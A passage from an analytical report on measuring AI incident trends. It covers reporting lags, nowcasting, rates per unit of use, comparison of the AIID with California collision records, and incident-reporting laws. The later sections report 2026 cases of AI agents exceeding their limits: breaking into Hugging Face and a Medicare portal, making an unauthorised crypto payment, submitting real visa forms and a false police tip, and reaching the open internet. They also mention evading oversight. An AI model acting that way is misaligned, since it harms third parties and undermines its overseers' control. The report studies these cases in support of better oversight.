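mean delay = e^(2.84 + 2.59²/2) ≈ 490 days

share of reports after 180 days ≈ 18%.

A six-month window doesn't fit this model. Under the model, the window leaves out 18% of reports instead of the expected 5% or so, and the 95th percentile of the lag is more than three years. Discarding lags of over five years explains only part of the difference. Cutting the model off at five years lowers the mean lag to about 110 days, but 15% of reports still arrive after 180 days, and the 95th percentile is about 20 months.

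The observed mean of 170 days is also hard to reconcile with the window. If 95% of lags were shorter than six months, the slowest 5% could add at most 91 days to the mean, even if they all took five years. The other 95% would then have to average at least 83 days, but half of all lags in the model are 17 days or less. The mean may include lags that the researchers left out when they set the window.

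The choice of reports is another possible cause. Abraham and colleagues do not state whether they measured the lag to an incident's first report or to every report, and the average autonomous-vehicle incident has 7.5 reports. Only the first report matters for counting incidents. Suppose articles about a crash appear after 2 days, 30 days and 700 days, the last one about a trial. The average lag is 244 days, but the crash could have entered the database after 2 days. If the 170-day figure includes later articles, incidents become known much sooner, and a correction based on it would make recent counts too high. If it covers only first reports, the window is probably too short.

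The effect is small here. The AIID averages 0.6 autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, so losing 18% of them means losing about one a year.

Among recorded deepfake incidents after 2021, 97.7% were reported within four months. The researchers capped the correction for the latest month at five times the raw count. Because the median reporting lag is one day, at least about half of a month's reports should have arrived by the end of the month, so the correction factor should rarely exceed 2. Late discovery is a greater danger, since deepfake incidents before 2019 often came to light several years after they happened. If some incidents from 2024 surface in 2028, today's one-day median is too short because it leaves out incidents not yet reported, a problem called right truncation.

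### Dividing by use

A count can rise because a technology has become more dangerous or because more people use it. To separate the two, analysts divide the count by a measure of exposure, the amount of use that could lead to harm. For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues used the miles that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID listed 39 incidents and the vehicles drove 23.4 million miles, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate declined slightly, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

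The numerator and denominator don't match, because the incidents come from several places but the miles cover only California. Some of the 75 incidents also don't belong in the count. One concerns the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

Nobody records how often people make deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. From February to September 2025 the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period they examined, but the risk adjusted for this estimate of use was close to its historical average. The tools may have become less harmful per use, or stars may have grown faster than use, but the researchers did not determine which.

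They adjusted for attention with Google searches for the word "deepfake", using the regression

expected incidents = exposure × exp(a + b × time + c × time² + m × searches).

A one-standard-deviation increase in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.12). The direction of causation is also unclear. A shocking deepfake makes people search for "deepfake", so subtracting the incidents that searches predict can also remove real harm from the count.

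The researchers defined risk as the gap between the actual number of incidents and this prediction. Since the prediction already includes a curve over time, the gap shows only when incidents were above or below that curve, not whether risk grew over the whole period. They found a lasting rise from March 2022 and linked it to face-swapping tools such as Roop, but in their appendix they associate Roop with a surge in 2023. When they varied how quickly a star's weight declines over time, the estimated start of the rise moved to between September 2021 and February 2022.

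*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the insurance industry, compares incidents with use for the most advanced AI systems as a whole. Its incident index combines AIID entries, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts. This index roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the report's usage index, based on users, messages, computation and business spending, grew by about 350% a year. The ratio of incidents to use therefore fell by more than 80% over that period. Leaving out any single data source still gives a fall of about 70% or more.

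Late reports can't explain a fall of that size. If a fifth of the incidents from 2025 were still missing, the ratio would be 24% of its 2023 level instead of 20%. A change in news coverage could explain it. Chatbot mistakes that made the news in 2023 may no longer interest journalists, and if they covered only a fifth as many, AIID entries per use would fall by the same amount with no improvement in safety.

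### The comparison with California's collision records

Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report collisions to the DMV within ten days, even if the collisions get no news coverage. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check the AI Incident Database (AIID) from January 2019 to February 2025, a period they count as 85 months although the dates span 74. Monthly counts peaked at 4 incidents in the AIID and 22 collisions in the DMV reports.

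The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123. Shifting the AIID series by two months raised it to 0.199, the highest value for any shift of up to six months in either direction. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and even the highest would account for only 4% of the variation.

The phases barely agreed either. The researchers classified each month once from the AIID and once from the DMV data, and the two phases matched in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was

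(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Part of this failure was unavoidable. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never occurred in the DMV data. At most 39 months could have matched, and 13 did.

Reporting delay is a poor explanation for the mismatch. The AIID series uses incident dates, so late reports leave gaps in recent months but don't move incidents into later ones. Reports about crashes in 2019 or 2021 also had years to arrive. Abraham and colleagues interpret the two-month peak as a sign of slow media coverage, which would require many incidents to carry the date of an article instead of the event.

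Small counts explain part of the low correlation. If California averages 10 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the AIID includes a random 7% of them, the expected correlation between the two monthly counts is only about 0.4, because chance strongly affects which months have an entry. The actual correlation was even lower, which suggests that the AIID's selection isn't random.

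The clearest evidence of selective coverage comes from the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet. Its collisions in the state's records fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. Over the following six months, the average risk score based on the AIID rose because the suspension attracted so much coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but an analyst using only the AIID could not have told that the cars had stopped operating. A nowcast can't correct this, because the missing collisions would never have been reported in the news.

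### What experts could add

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a statistical model of AIID data can't determine the phase on its own. They propose that a panel of experts decide, using the incident reports, the statistics and their knowledge of the industry.

To show how this might work, they worked through the autonomous-vehicle case themselves. They set aside incidents involving Teslas, which a human driver must supervise, and focused on California. From the remaining reports they picked out three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo, another robotaxi company, in February 2016; Cruise's expansion, visible in a crash in June 2022; and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. The last two match important changes in the state's records.

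The method is plausible, but the demonstration is weak evidence for it. No panel took part, and the researchers already had the collision records when they chose the turning points. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on the number of miles driven. An expert who starts from that assumption can notice a new fleet but will miss a software update that makes an existing fleet less safe. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in risk. A fairer test would give experts the AIID reports for a state whose collision records they had not seen, then compare their judgements with the records.

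### When only two incidents are known

Even with a perfect delay model, an estimate based on a handful of reports is imprecise. Suppose the AIID lists two incidents of some kind for last month, and 40% of a month's incidents normally appear by this point. The simple nowcast is 2/0.4 = 5 incidents.

Let N be the final count. If each incident independently has a 40% chance of having appeared, the probability of seeing exactly two is

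[N(N − 1)/2] × 0.4² × 0.6^(N − 2).

If every value of N was equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the probability of each N is proportional to this expression. The 90% interval for N runs from 2 to 13. If the previous month's total was 5, there is a 54% chance that last month's total will be higher and a 32% chance that it will be lower, so the data barely indicate whether the count is rising or falling.

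The incident count for a month with no reports is also uncertain. The simple nowcast is zero, but the same calculation gives a 90% interval from 0 to 5. This matters for autonomous vehicles, because 57% of the months in the AIID series have no incidents.

The estimate depends as much on the prior as on the data. If the analyst assumes that incidents still occur at the long-run average of 0.6 a month, there is about a 70% chance that the two known incidents are the only ones. But the analyst usually wants to find out whether the rate has changed, and this calculation assumes it hasn't.

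Abraham and colleagues classified autonomous vehicles as being in "rapid expansion" as of February 2025, the last month of their data. The nowcast for that month was four incidents, so one or two reports could have changed the label. Their forecast for the following months was 0.8 incidents, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. The interval includes negative counts, which are impossible, and this shows that the method wasn't designed for such small numbers.

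Combining months or related types of incident gives a relatively more precise estimate. With 20 known incidents and the same 40% completeness, the 90% interval is roughly 38 to 67. The upper end is less than twice the lower end, compared with more than six times for two incidents. But combining loses detail, so a yearly total can't show a change that began in the spring.

### What a trend claim needs

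A claim that AI incidents are rising or falling should start from counts by the date of the event, because the dates when reports were published or entered in a database can reverse the order of events. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with companies' earlier risk disclosures. If they had used database dates throughout, they would have credited companies with advance disclosure in 106 cases where the filing came after the harm had begun.

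Recent counts also need a nowcast with an interval. Leaving out the latest months is simpler but may not correct enough for late reports. Mengesha and colleagues' software for searching incident databases leaves out the latest three months, then compares the two most recent complete periods. If the delay model for autonomous vehicles applied and each period were a year, about 85% of the later year's incidents would have appeared by then, compared with 92% of the earlier year's. A steady number of incidents would seem to fall by 8%, which is more than the change of up to about 5% that their classification treats as flat.

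The software also does not report a trend if either period has fewer than three matching incidents. This threshold is low. If nine incidents fell at random into two equal periods, the later period would have at least twice as many as the earlier one about a quarter of the time.

The claim also needs a fixed definition, including the unit of counting. Mengesha and colleagues write each question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have some exposure], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" For chatbots and self-harm, the AIID had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The number of harmful conversations in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries described large numbers of users. An analyst could report a sixfold increase by counting entries, or an increase of at least 5,000-fold by counting conversations.

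A claim about incident trends also needs a measure of use, which can reverse the conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 US crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. They estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes almost doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

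The 2025 mileage is the weak point because it depends on Waymo's share of all autonomous miles. Mengesha and colleagues had two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%, and used the average. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles with 49% and about 7.5 with 68%. The rate falls in both cases, so the decline is much better supported than any trend in the AIID's 75 incidents.

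## Reporting deadlines and who controls the delay

California's collision reports gave a better record of robotaxi crashes than databases built from news stories, because companies had to file the reports. Lawmakers now require similar reports from developers of the most powerful AI models. But these developers have much more control over when anyone else finds out about a problem, because the evidence that an AI agent misbehaved in a test may sit unread in their logs, while a robotaxi company can hardly overlook a crash.

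### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury
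- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last kind can apply before anyone is harmed. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition.

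The EU's AI Act has a broader category, the "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

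| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Anonymised annual totals, from 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Anonymised annual totals, from 2028 |
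| EU, general-purpose models | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No publication required |
| EU, high-risk systems (postponed) | National market surveillance authority | At most 15 days from awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | No publication required |

The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and, for the new office, from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and both exempt the individual reports from public-records requests.

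In the EU, a voluntary code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models 2 to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

No U.S. federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

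Reporting thresholds can matter more than deadlines. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta write that EU law's definition arguably doesn't cover the attack, while Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The same event could therefore appear in European data but not in California's.

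### What a 72-hour deadline limits

The delay between an event and its report has two parts:

report date − event date = (discovery date − event date) + (report date − discovery date).

A deadline that runs from discovery limits only the second part of the delay, between discovery and reporting. OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how long the first part, before discovery, can be. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

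The notice came 83 days after the breach, and about 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented it. If a 72-hour deadline had applied from 12 August, the notice would have been due on 15 August, 57 days after the breach. California's 15 days would have allowed 69. (The breach probably met neither state's definition. Fischer and Presta write that no such breakout has clearly done so.)

The enacted text of SB 53 counts the 15-day deadline from discovery of the incident, although a California State Assembly committee analysis describes it as 15 days from the incident itself.

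New York's reporting period starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. But the period never starts if nobody looks for incidents. Finding them can take a large search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes one that found four models that had reached the open internet. A congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its test environments before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The laws' reporting deadlines don't depend on either answer, so a developer that rarely checks its logs will face few deadlines.

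### Dated cases from 2026

The table gives the known dates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to authorities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| OpenAI, all 19 published cases | January to 6 October, mostly May or June | Unknown for most | Unknown for most | By 16 October |
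| One of the 19, a cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September, day unknown | Unknown | Week of 16 October |
| Anthropic, visa forms | 1 in May, 19 in August | Unknown | Unknown | By 9 October |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | By 9 October |

The government also took time to process the Medicare notice. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public disclosure on 24 September. The AI Incident Database later added the breach under the earlier date of 18 June.

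Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the delay as 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. This count mixes American and Australian dates. The breach happened on 18 June in American time but 19 June in Australian time, and 10 September is the Australian date of the email. Using either country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page, including four that OpenAI added that week. All four happened in June, but OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. In one of the four, a model made an unauthorised payment with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

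A chart of the 19 cases by event date would show a peak in May and June, followed by a decline. The decline could be real, because OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, or it could be a result of right truncation. If a case typically takes three months to find and publish, most cases from August and September would still be missing in mid-October. Some delays are much shorter, since the most recent case, in which an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on 6 October, appeared within ten days. Without a discovery date for each case, nobody can estimate F(d) or tell how much of the decline is real.

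Even fewer dates are known for Anthropic's visa application case. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one and submitted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August, none of which the government had processed when the problem was discovered. If Anthropic published the case on 9 October, it did so 131 to 161 days after the May application and 39 to 69 days after those in August. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the company notified every agency involved, but it is not known when it notified the State Department. An analyst must also decide whether to count the 20 applications as one incident, two or 20.

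The sequence of events is clearer for the police tip. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have made little difference.

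### When the delay depends on the content

A nowcast can correct for slow reports if the delays are consistent. A developer, however, might report harmless incidents within days and damaging ones only after months. The delay may be innocent, since serious incidents can take longer to investigate. But the developer also has a motive to delay because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor what a company knew and when.

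Suppose developers report 80% of minor incidents within 30 days, but only 20% of serious ones. In a usual month, with 20 minor incidents and 5 serious ones, they report 17 of the 25 in time, so F(30) is 0.68. In a month with a higher proportion of serious incidents, F(30) would be lower.

| | Usual month | Bad month |
|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents | 20 | 10 |
| Serious incidents | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 30 |
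| Reported within 30 days | 17 | 12 |
| Nowcast (reports ÷ 0.68) | 25 | 18 |

Serious incidents have quadrupled, but the nowcast has fallen by more than a quarter. Each kind of incident is still reported as quickly as before, and only the mix of kinds has changed.

Separate nowcasts for minor and serious incidents would solve this problem. The bad month has 8 minor reports and 4 serious ones, which give 8/0.8 = 10 and 4/0.2 = 20, both correct. But suppose the bad month alarms the developer's lawyers, and only 1 of the 20 serious incidents is reported within 30 days. The nowcast for serious incidents is then 1/0.2 = 5, the same as in a usual month. The analyst can't detect the error from data on past delays, because the rise in serious incidents that the nowcast was meant to measure also caused the longer delay.

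Investigating less does more lasting damage to the data than reporting late, because an incident that nobody finds never enters the record.

The 2026 cases show that developers control the timing, but not that any of them deliberately delayed the worst news. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about an incident involving a German wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it. OpenAI added four June cases in October and marked two of them "critical". That would fit a pattern of slower reports for serious cases, but testing for that pattern would require severity ratings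 and discovery dates for all 19 cases.

### The case for slower reports

Early reports can be wrong because, in the first few days, a developer may not know which model acted, whether it reached anyone else's systems, or whether two alarms came from the same event. OpenAI said it had wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it wants its studies of two incidents to be thorough and will share more in the following weeks.

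A short deadline could also bring in more duplicate reports and reports of harmless events. Suppose a 72-hour rule produces 100 first reports a year, and 30 turn out to be duplicates or harmless. A count of first reports would then be 43% higher than the true total of 70. Developers who fear penalties might report every anomaly, which would leave officials less time for the serious ones.

These reasons justify treating a first report as provisional, but they only weakly support withholding it. Services Australia was still working to confirm and fix the vulnerability in mid-September, about a month after OpenAI had documented the breach. An incomplete warning in August would have let the agency start sooner. OpenAI later acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings earlier.

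Staged reports can provide both speed and accuracy. Developers who follow the EU code of practice submit a first report by the deadline, update it while the incident remains unresolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California and New York allow developers to amend a report but don't require them to, so a mistaken first report could remain uncorrected. An analyst can correct the total for false reports if their share is stable and developers or officials record which reports they later withdrew.

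### What a new law does to a time series

A new reporting law usually leads developers to report more of the incidents they find and to report them sooner, and its legal definition determines which incidents count. Any of these effects can be mistaken for a change in the danger itself.

Suppose there are 100 incidents a month both before and after a law takes effect. Before the law, developers eventually report 30 of them, 10 within a month. Afterwards they report 90, 81 within a month. An analyst who still assumes that a third of reports arrive in the first month will multiply 81 by 3 and get 243, so incidents will seem to have risen about eightfold from 30. With the correct new delay, the nowcast is 81/0.9 = 90, which is the right number of reports, but it is still three times the earlier figure because the law increased reporting.

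A company's own policy can have the same effect. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI published six cases at once on 16 September 2026, the first under a new disclosure framework. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should reveal more incidents, while its internet restrictions should prevent some. Readers can't separate these effects using only the number of published cases.

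A law can also reduce the number of reports a state receives. California and New York may each designate a federal reporting rule as an acceptable substitute for their own. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, but California's SB 53 does not. If developers switched to a federal system, California's count could drop to zero without any improvement in safety.

The annual state reports will be hard to use as a time series even without such a switch. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Each report will cover incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since the previous one, so a backlog of reviews would move incidents into a later year's report, regardless of when they happened. The same incident could also be counted in both California's and New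 York's totals, and readers may not be able to remove the duplicates because the figures are anonymised. An empty first report could mean that nothing serious happened, that no incident met the narrow definition, or that developers had not found the ones that did.

Analysts can prepare for the scheduled breaks on 1 January 2027 in New York and Illinois, and on the two later dates for high-risk systems in the EU. They should estimate reporting delays separately before and after each date. To compare totals across a break, they need a category that both the old and new rules cover, such as deaths, and even then better enforcement could raise the count.

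### Proposals for better reporting

The US government began building a federal reporting system in October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed its incidents on government websites, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*; Hoefer). The task force then put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance asking developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. The guidance also creates channels for sharing near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

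GovAI, a think tank, makes seven recommendations for state and EU rules. Three of them would directly improve the data.

Mandatory reporting of near misses would make nowcasts more precise by supplying many more events. But the number of near misses a developer finds depends even more on how hard it looks, so a careful company could appear more dangerous than a careless one. Comparing companies would require measuring how much activity each one had searched.

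GovAI also proposes that regulators specify which data developers must preserve. Months later, an investigator with complete logs can still establish when the event occurred and when the developer first had evidence of a problem.

Its third relevant proposal is to pilot safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. This addresses the motive to delay damaging reports. The protection should depend on how soon after discovery a company reports and whether it follows up. Otherwise, a company could qualify with a vague first report and never complete the investigation.

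None of the seven recommendations sets a deadline for finding incidents. A regulator could add one by requiring developers to search their logs within, say, 30 days of each run. Combined with a 72-hour reporting deadline, this would limit the total delay to 33 days for anything the search can detect.

Auditors could estimate what the search misses by examining a random sample of runs. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents in a million runs, and auditors find 6 in a random 100,000. The estimated total is 60, three times the reported number. With only 6 findings, the 95% interval runs from about 22 to 131, but even the lower end is above the reported 20. Unlike a nowcast, this estimate doesn't depend on when the developer chooses to report.

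### The minimum record

The California and New York laws specify the same four items for an incident report: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Only one of these is a date, and a usable record needs at least five. The list omits the discovery date, although California's deadline runs from it. Unless the state asks for it separately, officials can't tell from the form whether a report was on time.

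| Date | What it is for | Among the four required items? |
|---|---|---|
| Event (start and end, with time zone) | Placing the incident in the right period | Yes, as a single date |
| Discovery | Separating slow detection from slow reporting | No |
| Report to the authority | Checking the deadline and building a reporting triangle | No, but the office can record when the report arrives |
| Official confirmation | Distinguishing provisional from mature labels | No |
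| Each revision | Reconstructing earlier vintages | No |

The record should also state how the developer found the incident, which definition was in force, and how severe the incident seemed at each stage. An identifier shared between authorities would let them remove duplicates without publishing the developer's name. The record should list the publication date separately, because the public may learn of an incident weeks after the authorities do.

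Some dates will remain unknown, and the record should mark them as unknown instead of substituting the date of the report. It can still include the earliest and latest possible dates. For example, Anthropic must have discovered the August visa applications between 1 August and 9 October, and an analyst can use that range when estimating delays.
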